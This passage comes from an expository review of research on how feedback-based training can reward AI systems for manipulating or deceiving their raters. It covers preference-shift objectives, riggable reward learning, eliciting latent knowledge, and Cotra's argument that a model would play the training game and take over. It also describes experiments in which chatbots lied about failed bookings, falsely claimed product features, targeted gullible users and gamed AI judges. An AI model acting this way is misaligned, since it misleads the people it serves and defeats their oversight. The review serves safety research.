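Once the rater can change, it is unclear which version of them the system should try to please. For example, a rater named Bob might not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want more of them if they won him over. His reaction to the first one scores −100, and once he is converted, his reaction to each later one scores +100. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

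Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Does Bob, initially opposed, see conspiracy theories? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Yes, over three or more steps | Rewards turning people into easier raters |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes | Ignores all earlier objections |
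| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | Can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | No | Gives up on helping people develop better views |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with a ban on influencing them | No | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for a single step | No | Still rewards influence that pays at once |
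| Privileged reward | A version of the person that the developer considers correct | Depends on the version | Requires the developer to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every possible version, none of which may prefer inaction | No | Often permits only inaction |

Several objectives that protect Bob fail in other cases. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that follows his initial wishes will push him into poetry and keep him there, however much he comes to hate it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

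They consider standard RLHF for language models most similar to the final-reward objective, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. It also resembles the myopic objective when training optimizes only one answer at a time.

Their Theorem 1 covers a simple deterministic world where a person has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first after entering the second. If the system can earn a higher average real-time reward in the second state than it ever could in the first, then over a long enough horizon, every optimal policy moves the person into the second state. The system loses reward once to make the change, while the gains keep accumulating. In the installation example, the gain from a single reassuring message doesn't make up for the lost reward over one installation, but if the message's effect lasted, the gains would make up for the loss by the third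 installation.

### Changed beliefs and changed preferences

Most of this theory concerns preferences, which differ from false beliefs in important ways. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for fast food. The assistant learns that easing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice might now care less about her health, or she might now wrongly believe that fast food is harmless, and her ratings could be identical in both cases.

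If her preferences have changed, it's hard to say which Alice the assistant should serve, but if she has only acquired a false belief, her old and new judgements can be checked against the facts about fast food. Carroll and colleagues say it would be strange to treat a change of belief as a change in what she values, and suggest scoring outcomes as she would with correct beliefs. That amounts to a privileged-reward objective in which the privileged rater is the correctly informed one. It gives developers a better target, but their ratings come from the misled rater, so they still need to find out what a correctly informed one would say.

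The results about incentives still apply, because they depend only on how scores change. The assumption that the person never changes back is less plausible for beliefs, since a rater may discover the truth. Suppose the rater in the installation example finds some hidden failures before rating and scores each at its true value of −5. After three reassuring messages, honest logging again scores higher than hiding failures if the rater finds more than 43% of the hidden failures. If the assistant can send unlimited messages, that threshold rises to 58%.

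Planning further ahead can make a system safer if users eventually discover that it misled them. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that gains clicks from misleading headlines but later loses its users' trust. If it plans only one step ahead, it always chooses clickbait, but a longer horizon lets it account for the lost trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But the same change could also reward slower kinds of influence, such as encouraging addictive habits, and it wouldn't help against a false belief that users never have occasion to test.

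### Learning that the system can't rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn what their goal is while they pursue it. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer as final. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child who has settled on banking, while being a doctor is worth only 1 to a child who has settled on medicine. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking teaches the child nothing, and the child chooses the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

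They call a learning process riggable if the system's choice of policy changes, on average, which reward function it learns. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions that the process might settle on after a complete history h. The process is unriggable if, from every point onwards, the sum

sum over h of P(h | policy) × e(h)

is the same for every policy.

Similarly, a rational person can't expect an informative test result to move their belief in a particular direction before they read it, because the possible shifts balance out on average. The reassuring messages break this rule because they lower the rater's suspicion whether or not the assistant hides anything. They therefore influence the rater without giving any evidence about the installation.

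Unriggability doesn't rule out all manipulation. In one example, a coin toss decides which colour a chess program plays, and the program normally earns reward when that colour wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns reward when its opponent wins. Either way, each colour is equally likely to be the one whose win earns reward, so the process is unriggable. The program still reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

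A stronger condition, which Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceability, prevents this. It requires the goal to depend only on facts that the system's actions can reveal but not alter. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals the same fact. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse, that each unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average learned reward, given a large enough set of possible environments. The goals in that counterpart can be odd mixtures, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

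A riggable process can also make a system avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues simulated the child as a robot that could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would say "doctor". Asking would have committed the robot to the less rewarding goal, so it learned not to ask and took the money. The robot calculated that this was worth 4.9, treating the two careers as equally likely to be right, but it was worth −0.1 by the goal the mother would have stated. An assistant could similarly gain by steering a rater away from the test results on the town's water.

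Their solution is to base the goal on what would have happened without the system's influence. Suppose that in an hour someone will write the system's reward function on paper and put it in an envelope. If we tell the system to maximise whatever the envelope then contains, it has an incentive to write the note itself. We can remove that incentive by telling it to maximise what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the system on. For RLHF, this would mean scoring an answer as raters would have scored it had the system never influenced them.

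Everitt and colleagues point out that a system could estimate how raters would judge without its influence if the causes behind their judgements worked the same way with and without it. A developer might also recruit raters who have never used the system. That would help if the system reassures its users privately, but not if the whole town reads its news summaries. It would also discard useful influence, because a rater who learned the truth from the system would count for no more than one who never heard it.

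Another approach is to treat ratings only as evidence about what people want. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a system designed this way gains from making the evidence more informative, not more favourable. But the designer has to specify how ratings arise, including ratings from people the system has misled, and the usual choice rule doesn't cover those. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. RLHF on a deployed product fits that description whenever new user feedback can change the reward model.

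### When training would reward the groundwork

With myopic training, each reassuring message earns −0.1 and gets no credit for the approval that comes later, so the model learns not to send it. The model can still learn to hide errors from raters who are already trusting, whether their trust comes from another product, a news story or the model's own earlier messages.

Multi-turn rewards restore the missing credit most directly. If the rater scores a whole conversation, or training adds up the scores from all its turns, three messages followed by a hidden failure share a total score of 4.11. Training might still not find this strategy. Starting from honest logging, adding one message lowers the score to 3.4, and sending one message and then hiding errors gives only 3.45. The model would have to try a longer combination before its score improved.

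Repeated retraining can produce the same strategy gradually. Carroll and colleagues analyse a recommender that always picks the item with the highest predicted long-term result, such as the total time a user will watch during a session. Each choice looks myopic, since the recommender doesn't plan its later choices. But its developer keeps retraining the predictor on data from the latest version. If the predictions are accurate enough, this cycle converges on the policy that full reinforcement learning would find. The recommender's effective horizon is therefore the longest horizon over which the predictor estimates results.

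Applied to the installation example, this takes three rounds. Suppose the assistant can send up to three messages, and a predictor estimates the total score that will follow each choice. It begins with honest logging and no messages, apart from a few random experiments:

1. The first round of data shows that hiding errors beats honesty once a rater has received a message. The assistant learns to hide errors from those raters, but still has no reason to send the first message.
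2. In the second round, raters who have received one message give higher scores after two more. The assistant learns to keep reassuring them.
3. The predictor now links the first message to a total of 4.11, so the assistant sends it too.

Carroll and colleagues note that in real systems, long-term results are hard to predict, users change for reasons besides the recommendations, and recommenders often filter and reorder what the predictor selects. Retraining on immediate ratings alone also doesn't lengthen the system's horizon. According to Kumar and colleagues, a system that learns entirely from data collected before it acts has little or no opportunity to tamper, but they expect developers to alternate between collecting data, training and deployment, which lets one version influence the feedback that trains the next.

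Selection among versions of a system can reward influence even when each version learns only to improve its immediate results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by understanding its users better or by making them more predictable.

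In Krueger and colleagues' simplest test of reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating reduced its immediate reward by 0.5 points and raised its reward in the next round by 1 point. A truly myopic agent should never cooperate, and ordinary myopic training almost always produced agents that didn't. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate, even though each still trained only on its immediate reward. Agents that had cooperated earlier were receiving the extra points when selection took place, so their behavior spread.

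The effect appeared even when selection followed every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this was because an agent cooperating now had probably cooperated just before, so cooperation was correlated with high scores. A myopic learner could pick up this correlation without any selection. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

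A developer could create similar selection by giving several versions of a chatbot to separate groups of users and keeping the one with the best ratings after a month. Each version's final ratings would partly reflect what its earlier answers had led its users to believe. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, would mean rotating users among the versions, so that competitors would benefit from the beliefs a version had instilled. In the simple tests, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary myopic training, though agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time in some small populations.

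Context swapping didn't work well in a more elaborate simulation of a news recommender. In this simulation, showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users returned more often when the recommendations interested them more. Krueger and colleagues based the first effect partly on evidence that people find a false news story more believable after seeing it, but they modelled interests, not beliefs. They also built this change in interests into the simulation, so the experiment tests whether selection amplifies it and can't show whether real users would change.

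When population-based training added selection, the recommenders' accuracy rose faster, and users' interests changed sooner and further. This extra drift appeared only among recommenders that predicted clicks with more than about 60% accuracy. Below that level, selection produced less drift than ordinary training.

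## Arguments about systems far more capable than their raters

A more capable assistant completes more installations, so it has fewer failures to hide, but it is also better at hiding them. The formal results don't settle which of these changes matters more. Several researchers have argued informally that deception will become a bigger problem as systems come to know more than their raters. Their case rests on four claims:

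1. Raters approve some false statements, and their errors follow patterns that a system can learn.
2. As systems become more capable, they make more statements that raters can't judge.
3. Correct feedback on the statements that raters can judge doesn't ensure honesty about the rest.
4. More capable systems are better at finding falsehoods that raters will approve.

### Statements that raters can't judge

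In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) explain how training on people's scores, clicks, purchases or donations could produce useful falsehoods that nobody intended. People can tell at a glance whether a headline is witty, but checking whether it is true takes time. If they don't reliably penalise falsehoods, the system will probably produce some.

Careful evaluators with clear criteria could correct much of this. But Evans and colleagues think people would struggle to evaluate statements they couldn't have produced themselves. They compare the extreme case to a hunter-gatherer assessing the claim that our galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars. If evaluators penalise whatever they can't verify, nobody benefits from the system's superior knowledge, but if they accept it, the system can lie freely.

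This limit doesn't apply to every difficult statement. Many people can check a proof or run a program that they couldn't have written, and scientists can use laboratory experiments to test protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. In 2021, Evans and colleagues wrote that groups of human experts outperformed AI on almost all questions. That is no longer true in parts of mathematics, but computers can often check the proofs there.

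Raters have more difficulty when the evidence is as hard to judge as the conclusion. Anyone can compare the town's lead tests with the legal limit, but few people could tell whether a long statistical analysis supports the conclusion that the lead hadn't affected children's school results.

### The vault and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines whether developers could simply ask a system what it knows, using the example of an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers many sequences of actions and predicts what the vault's camera would show after each. People judge the predicted footage, and the system learns to choose actions that lead to footage they like.

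Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake and another might make the camera show a false picture, and the footage would look fine in both cases. A comment in the discussion of *ARC's first technical report* gives a reason to expect such sequences: it is easier to control what the camera shows than to control everything else in the room.

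To predict the false picture, the system must in some sense have calculated that someone would tamper with the camera. Developers could therefore add a "reporter", a part of the network that uses these internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train the reporter on simple cases where people know the answer, and hope that it also answered truthfully in complicated ones.

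Two different reporters could pass that training. A *direct translator* puts what the system has worked out into human terms. A *human simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from the footage and the list of actions. In the simple cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. But if the system replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

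An assistant asked about the town's water could likewise report unpublished test results it has read, or it could report what a resident who follows the local news would believe. Residents would not rate the first answer higher unless they had another way to learn the results.

Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. Suppose raters label 10,000 simple cases and get 100 of them wrong. A direct translator that is always right matches only 9,900 labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000. Training would then favour the simulator, even though 99% of the labels are correct.

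Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several ways to collect better data. In one, a person would operate the vault, try to fool the other raters, and then label what really happened. This would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an exceptionally thorough observer who checks for every trick a person could invent. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

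AI assistants could also teach people more of what the system has learned. But explaining a discovery might take much more computation than making it, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu want a method that needs little more computation than ordinary training. The method must also work in the worst case, so they reject a candidate as soon as they find a plausible way for it to fail. Their counterexamples don't show how likely those failures are.

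### Whether honesty carries over

A system that learns to be honest about questions people can check may also be honest about questions they can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu find this "prima facie plausible", because the system already has to understand the situation, and the most natural way to answer may be to translate that understanding into words. Evans and colleagues consider it very unclear whether honesty would carry over in this way.

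*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to analyse the problem. Correct feedback can give a system an incentive to answer honestly in some circumstances. But Friedl proves that no feedback-based training that depends only on a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect. The theorem doesn't show that such training usually fails, and it doesn't cover training that also uses information about a system's internal workings.

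Researchers could get better evidence about how often honesty carries over by training a model on questions that raters answer correctly, then testing it on questions where the same raters are confidently wrong and the researchers know the truth. An honest model would contradict the raters when it knew the right answer, while a model that had learned to simulate them would agree with them. Choosing harder questions wouldn't be enough, because the two kinds of model give the same answer whenever the raters are right.

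Even a good result would leave some doubt about questions no person can answer, because researchers would have to assume that the model behaves the same way on those questions as on the ones they tested.

### Selection without a plan

Training can select for answers that exploit raters even if the system never reasons about the raters. Evans and colleagues describe a developer who wants clicks and doesn't consider that falsehoods might attract them, and a system that barely understands what makes a statement false. They expect the developer would eventually notice but might have little incentive to fix a successful product.

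Greater capability strengthens this process because the system can write a wider range of convincing answers and learn more precisely which answers suit which people. Evans and colleagues warn that a conversational system could lie to those who know least about a topic and tell the truth to those who could expose it. Selection alone could produce this pattern. If false answers about water safety score well with most residents but badly with chemists, training will favour false answers for people who don't sound like chemists.

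But selection can only strengthen what a system has already tried, so a rater must approve a falsehood, or something similar, before training can make it more common. Developers who keep their training data can therefore look for false answers that received high scores and check whether such answers became more frequent afterwards.

### A system that reasons about its raters

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) describes a system that could anticipate its raters' mistakes. Cotra, who co-wrote the vault example, imagines a company that uses human feedback on many different tasks to train a model called Alex until it can do advanced scientific research. By then Alex would understand how the company trained it, what its raters look for and what they don't know. Cotra compares it to a student who knows how a professor's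 political views affect essay grades.

Training rewards Alex for behaviour that looks good to its raters. Cotra argues that Alex would therefore learn to manage their impressions and to deceive them when that earned a higher score. She calls this "playing the training game". If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s and Alex had discovered that the Earth orbits the Sun, it would probably have earned more reward by lying about it.

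Better raters would make fewer mistakes, but Alex could learn to exploit those that remained. If the company penalised every lie it caught, Alex could learn to avoid only the lies it expected the company to catch. Cotra argues that honesty could at best get as much reward as playing the training game, and only if Alex never met a case in training where it could see that deception would get more. Some researchers have suggested to her that training might favour honesty anyway, as a simpler or more natural strategy. She isn't persuaded, and thinks it risky to rely on this when a dishonest strategy gets more reward.

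In the example of the Church, a system agrees with what its raters already believe, which is sycophancy. Cotra also expects systems to give raters new false beliefs. Even in the laboratory, Alex could earn reward by making its raters think it had done a better job than it had. It has more opportunities to do this once the company puts many copies of it to work. People can no longer follow the details, so they reward Alex for broad results such as profits. If Alex's goal were for people to believe it was doing a good job, it could eventually take control of "all the views humans have" of its work. When they asked for logs or bug reports, it could make up impressive ones.

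Cotra reaches this point by making strong assumptions, namely that the company races to build the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training is sufficient, and that the company takes only basic precautions. She presents the race and the weak precautions as simplifications, not predictions, and considers the exact story very unlikely. Her conclusion that Alex would probably try to take over goes well beyond winning approval for false claims.

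The argument about raters requires only that a model can predict some of their errors and that training rewards it for using those predictions. A model that earns rewards by fooling raters still doesn't necessarily adopt reward as its goal, because training might only strengthen a few narrow habits. Cotra accepts that Alex could end up with other goals, but expects it to behave much the same during training.

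*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) tested how well current models can predict changes in people's beliefs, using 1,035 interactions between people and AI. The models' predictions correlated at about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual changes, so they accounted for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation. The predictions were also systematically miscalibrated. A model that predicts its raters' beliefs this weakly would often be wrong about them, but even weak predictions could raise its average score over many conversations.

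Reasoning about raters would be harder to detect than selection. A system could use a trick the first time it expected the trick to work, so the training data might contain no earlier examples. It could also behave honestly whenever it expected a check. The two processes can also work together, since training may strengthen a model's habit of reasoning about its raters if that habit improves its scores.

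### When the truth is the easiest answer

A true answer tends to agree with the records, with what other experts say and with what happens next, while a false one may need further falsehoods to support it. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that systems with more power to choose their statements will often choose true ones, because true information is useful, but they still expect a well-chosen falsehood to do better in many situations.

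Whether a more capable system tells the truth or misleads its raters depends largely on how hard the truth is to find. A system has to do the analysis to answer correctly whether lead affected the town's children, but it can win approval with an analysis that only looks right to the rater. Greater capability makes both easier, so it could make either more likely. Some experiments with human raters suggest that training favours the truth when a model can learn it.

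But finding the truth doesn't help a system win approval if raters think the true answer is implausible. Researchers could measure how often this happens by giving raters the strongest true answer and the strongest false answer to the same question. If raters chose the false answers more often as the systems writing the answers improved, that would support the argument from capability, while a shift toward the true answers would count against it.

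### Later checks and independent sources

Raters can also change their minds after looking up the test results or learning the truth from the news, and developers can then correct the score. An example with invented numbers shows how much this could help.

Suppose approval is worth 1 and rejection 0. A false answer about the water wins approval 80% of the time, while the true one wins it only 50% of the time because it contradicts what most raters have heard. If someone later discovers that an answer was false, its score becomes −1. When the chance of discovery is d, the average score for a false answer is

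0.8(1 − d) − d = 0.8 − 1.8d.

The true answer scores 0.5 on average, so the false one does better only if d is below about 17%.

Now suppose raters discover 40% of falsehoods on half the questions and none on the other half. For a system that can't tell the two kinds of question apart, the average discovery rate is 20%. It would score 0.44 by always giving false answers, which is less than it would score by telling the truth. A more capable system that can tell them apart scores 0.65 by answering falsely only on the questions where raters discover no falsehoods, and truthfully on the rest.

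Developers could counter this by checking a random sample of answers thoroughly. If they checked one answer in five, and the checkers always found the truth, the system would no longer gain from false answers on either kind of question. With a penalty of −5 instead of −1, checking just over 5% would be enough. However, this works only for questions that the checkers can settle.

Checking against other sources helps only if the sources are independent of the system. Evans and colleagues expect that AI systems will eventually write most of the text on the web, which would make it harder to pick out accurate material. The random checks would also show how serious the problem is. If false answers were much more common on questions that raters rarely check, and difficulty didn't explain the difference, the system would probably have learned which questions it could answer falsely without being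 caught.

### What a model in training can reach

Annotators see a model's answers for a few minutes at a time, and the model usually has no other contact with them. It can't write the news they read at home, and myopic training doesn't reward it for influence whose benefits come later. Cotra agrees that the harm would be limited while a model remains in the laboratory. She compares its behaviour there to the white lies and self-promotion of employees, advertisers and politicians.

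A single answer can still persuade a rater or leave out important evidence, and the ratings themselves teach a model what people like. A model has much more opportunity to influence its raters if training continues after release. Cotra treats the sharp division between laboratory and deployment as a simplification, and she expects the most powerful systems to build on many years of training from the work of earlier, deployed versions. By then, some raters may have learned much of what they know from those earlier versions.

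Developers could test whether this matters by randomly assigning some people to use a system for several months and others to do without it, then having both groups rate the same set of true and false answers. A higher false-approval rate among the users would show that the system had made them easier to mislead. If the rates did not differ, the narrow channel would be a better defence than Cotra's argument suggests, at least over a few months.

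### Rival systems

A user who doubts one company's chatbot can ask another's, and a company that catches a competitor in a falsehood has a reason to publicise it. Developers can also use other AI systems as judges, or have two systems debate each other. Evans and colleagues suggest combining many AI evaluators built by different developers, so that their individual biases would tend to cancel out.

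Taking a majority vote among evaluators reduces errors only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five evaluators each judge 20% of answers wrongly. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 6% of the time. If all five learned from the same false reports and make the same errors, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, no better than a single evaluator.

Rivals may also have an incentive to avoid the truth. If most of the town believes the water was fine, a rival chatbot that contradicts them could lose approval. Researchers could measure how much rivals help by comparing systems from different companies on questions where raters are confidently wrong. Rivals would protect raters if at least some regularly gave the correct answer and raters changed their judgements after seeing it.

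## Training experiments with simulated raters

Researchers can test whether training rewards answers that exploit a rater's mistakes, and the cheapest way is to have another AI model do the rating. A simulated rater can score tens of thousands of answers, the experimenter controls what it sees, and no real person receives bad advice. In most of these experiments, the simulated rater will approve some false or harmful answers, and researchers measure whether the model being trained learns to exploit that weakness.

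### Learning where a rater is wrong

Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues, in *Tall Tales at Different Scales* (2023), deliberately gave a simulated rater false beliefs. The task was to answer questions about short passages. They built two judges from Llama 2, a language model made by Meta. They trained one on correct labels and the other on labels that were reversed for every question about fruit, so it marked true answers about fruit as false and false ones as true. They then trained several models on the biased judge's verdicts, using about 2,600 examples and varying the share that concerned fruit.

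The models learned to answer falsely about fruit. Larger models kept their false answers more closely to fruit and needed fewer fruit questions to learn where the judge went wrong. One version of GPT-3.5 read that apples are round, answered that they are square, and said it was sure when asked, although nobody had trained it to stand by its answers. When every training question was about fruit, the false answers spread to other topics. GPT-3.5 then answered truthfully only 13% of the time on a test where half the questions had nothing to do with fruit.

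In some cases the models still took in the correct information. When the passage described apples as low in potassium, GPT-3.5 answered that they contain a lot of it. When the researchers changed the passage to describe apples as high in potassium, the model answered that they are not a good source. A model can't reliably contradict a passage without using the information in it. Hofstätter and colleagues found many such cases but didn't count them systematically.

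A false belief about a single topic is easier to find than the scattered errors of real raters. Two studies from 2026 used AI judges with their existing weaknesses. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on grade-school maths problems. Each model wrote answers, judged them without seeing the solutions, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. In the main test, Zhou kept accuracy low by making a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) answer without working through the problem. Training raised the judge's approval rate from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

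In Zhou's test, nearly all of the gain in approval came from wrong answers that were accepted. Their share of all answers, which is Lang and colleagues' overestimation error in this case, rose from about 51% to about 72%.

The new errors also fooled judges that were not used in the training. A Gemma model from Google accepted 76% of the wrong answers written before training and 92% of those written afterwards, and a Llama model's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of approved ones, the gap between approval and accuracy did not widen, so the judge's reward was causing the inflated approval.

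The gap was much smaller when the model could reason step by step and got most problems right. On a set of factual questions that the model already answered truthfully 89% of the time, Zhou found no inflation. This fits the idea that a model is less likely to exploit its raters when it can find the truth, but the gap also shrinks partly because there are fewer wrong answers for a judge to overrate. In one of the tests with step-by-step reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training.

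Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested how much a better judge helps. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models on the same kind of problems against eight fixed judges, in 12 pairings. Approval rose in all 11 pairings where Wang measured it, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. The smaller model, with half a billion parameters, produced very different results under different judges:

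| Judge | Approval before and after training | Accuracy before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Rewarding correct answers didn't clearly improve this model either, so flaws in the best judge may not explain the model's lack of progress under it. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did gain about 5 percentage points when Wang rewarded correct answers. Even the strongest judge sometimes made odd mistakes, such as accepting a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

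Better judges seem to limit the damage. But in 11 of the 12 pairings the judge was at least as large as the model it rated, and in the other it solved the problems about as well as the model did. Wang's results therefore don't show what happens when a system knows far more than its rater, which is the case that worries Cotra and others.

### Lying about what the rater cannot see

All those judges saw the whole answer, whereas Lang and colleagues were concerned with raters who see only part of what a system did. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) set up a version of that problem with a working chatbot in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their study appeared some months before OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o.

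The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Another copy of the same model usually played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot towards the first group and away from the second, then collected new conversations and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings.

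| Setting | What the user brings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A strong wish to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | A request for tickets, a table or a room | To hide that the booking had failed |
| Advice | Doubts about whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so more users tried it |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

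The therapy and politics settings mainly show sycophancy, since the users arrive wanting a particular answer. In the booking setting, the chatbot itself creates a false belief. In one example, a user wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton*. After the user gives the date and theatre, the chatbot calls a booking tool, which returns an error because the database connection has failed. The user doesn't see the call or the error, and tends to give a low rating if the chatbot mentions the error.

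After training, the chatbot avoided that low rating by giving users a false belief about what had happened. It told them that the booking had gone through, or it kept asking for details as if it had never tried to book. It also changed what users wanted, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather, so that the failed booking no longer mattered to them.

The set-up gave the chatbot an unusually strong incentive to lie. The tool failed every time, so the chatbot could never earn a good rating by making a booking, and the conversation ended before the user could get to the theatre and find there were no tickets. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that constant failure is unrealistic. They were testing whether such behaviour could emerge, and they do not estimate how common it would be in a real product. They saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models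 with up to 27 billion parameters.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured how often a model deceives in a similar situation. A shopper who can see only the prices asks an assistant for a product with a certain feature. The assistant has a table of specifications, which may be incomplete. Liang and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF for immediate customer satisfaction. The trained model came from their group's earlier study of hindsight feedback, in which the rating comes after the customer learns how the purchase turned out.

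The researchers looked at the cheapest product in each scenario and varied what the assistant knew about the feature. The table gives the share of responses that claimed the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

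The trained assistant usually claimed the feature was present, regardless of the information it had. More than 80% of its responses earned the top satisfaction rating, a much higher share than before training.

This could mean that RLHF had left the model confused about the products. To check, Liang and colleagues devised a "Bullshit Index", named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. It compares what a model claims with what it seems to believe:

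index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between p, the probability the model gives to a statement when answering a multiple-choice question about it, and y, which is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims it is false. For this kind of correlation,

r = (average p when y is 1 − average p when y is 0) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

where σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements that the model claims are true.

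As an invented example, suppose an assistant claims half the features it is asked about and denies the other half. It gives the claimed features an average probability of 0.8 and the denied ones an average of 0.2. If σ is 0.35, r is about 0.86 and the index is 0.14. Now suppose training leads it to claim 90% of the features, averaging 0.51, and deny the rest, which average 0.41. The spread of its beliefs is unchanged, but r falls to about 0.09 and the index rises to 0.91. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would score close to 0, like an honest one, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs, but its r would be negative and the honest model's would be positive.

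RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model could still tell what was true but had mostly stopped reporting what it believed. This conclusion depends on treating a multiple-choice probability as a belief, which is reasonable but hard to verify. A model could draw on different information when it answers a test question than when it talks to a customer.

The experiment also measured how much different kinds of misleading language harmed the shopper. A rater who checked each sentence for accuracy would not catch literally true statements that create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns and omitting its risks. These statements became nearly twice as harmful after RLHF and did more damage than unsupported claims.

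Training with simulated customers doesn't always make a model lie this much. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, while GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities who chose between two pitches for each product. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to at most 1.4% for Qwen, and from 2.3% to at most 2.6% for Llama. In a test with social media posts, the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8% for Qwen but fell for Llama.

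The difference probably comes from how much the model gains by making a false claim. A pitch can attract customers in many honest ways, but the shoppers in *Machine Bullshit* wanted one particular feature, so the truth would disappoint them if the product lacked it.

### Finding the users who can be misled

Therapy chatbot users are unlikely to all reward it for encouraging a gambling habit, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with most simulated users rewarding good advice and only 2% rewarding encouragement of harmful habits. The chatbot could read notes about each user, which described some as easily convinced by their therapist and others as independent. It learned to encourage harmful habits in the 2% and give everyone else appropriate advice.

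The chatbot could target susceptible users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up test with equal numbers of each kind of user, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned that users who liked red would reward encouragement and those who liked blue would not. In another version, the chatbot had no clue until the user replied, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

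A developer could easily miss the harmful replies to susceptible users. If 2% of users are susceptible and the developer reads 100 conversations chosen at random, there is a 13% chance that none of them involves a susceptible user. Standard tests didn't detect the harmful replies either. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity, whose questions don't contain the cues that set off those replies.

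Evans and colleagues had warned that a system might lie only to people who couldn't catch it. Here a model learned that kind of selectivity from ratings alone, though it learned to target a taste for bad advice rather than a mistaken belief. Residents who would accept a false claim about the town's water might reveal themselves in similar ways, but Williams and colleagues didn't test such factual claims.

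A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. This gives annotators some protection from targeting, but less when they hold conversations with the model they are rating. A chatbot that remembers its users has far more information it could use to target them.

### Safety training and filters

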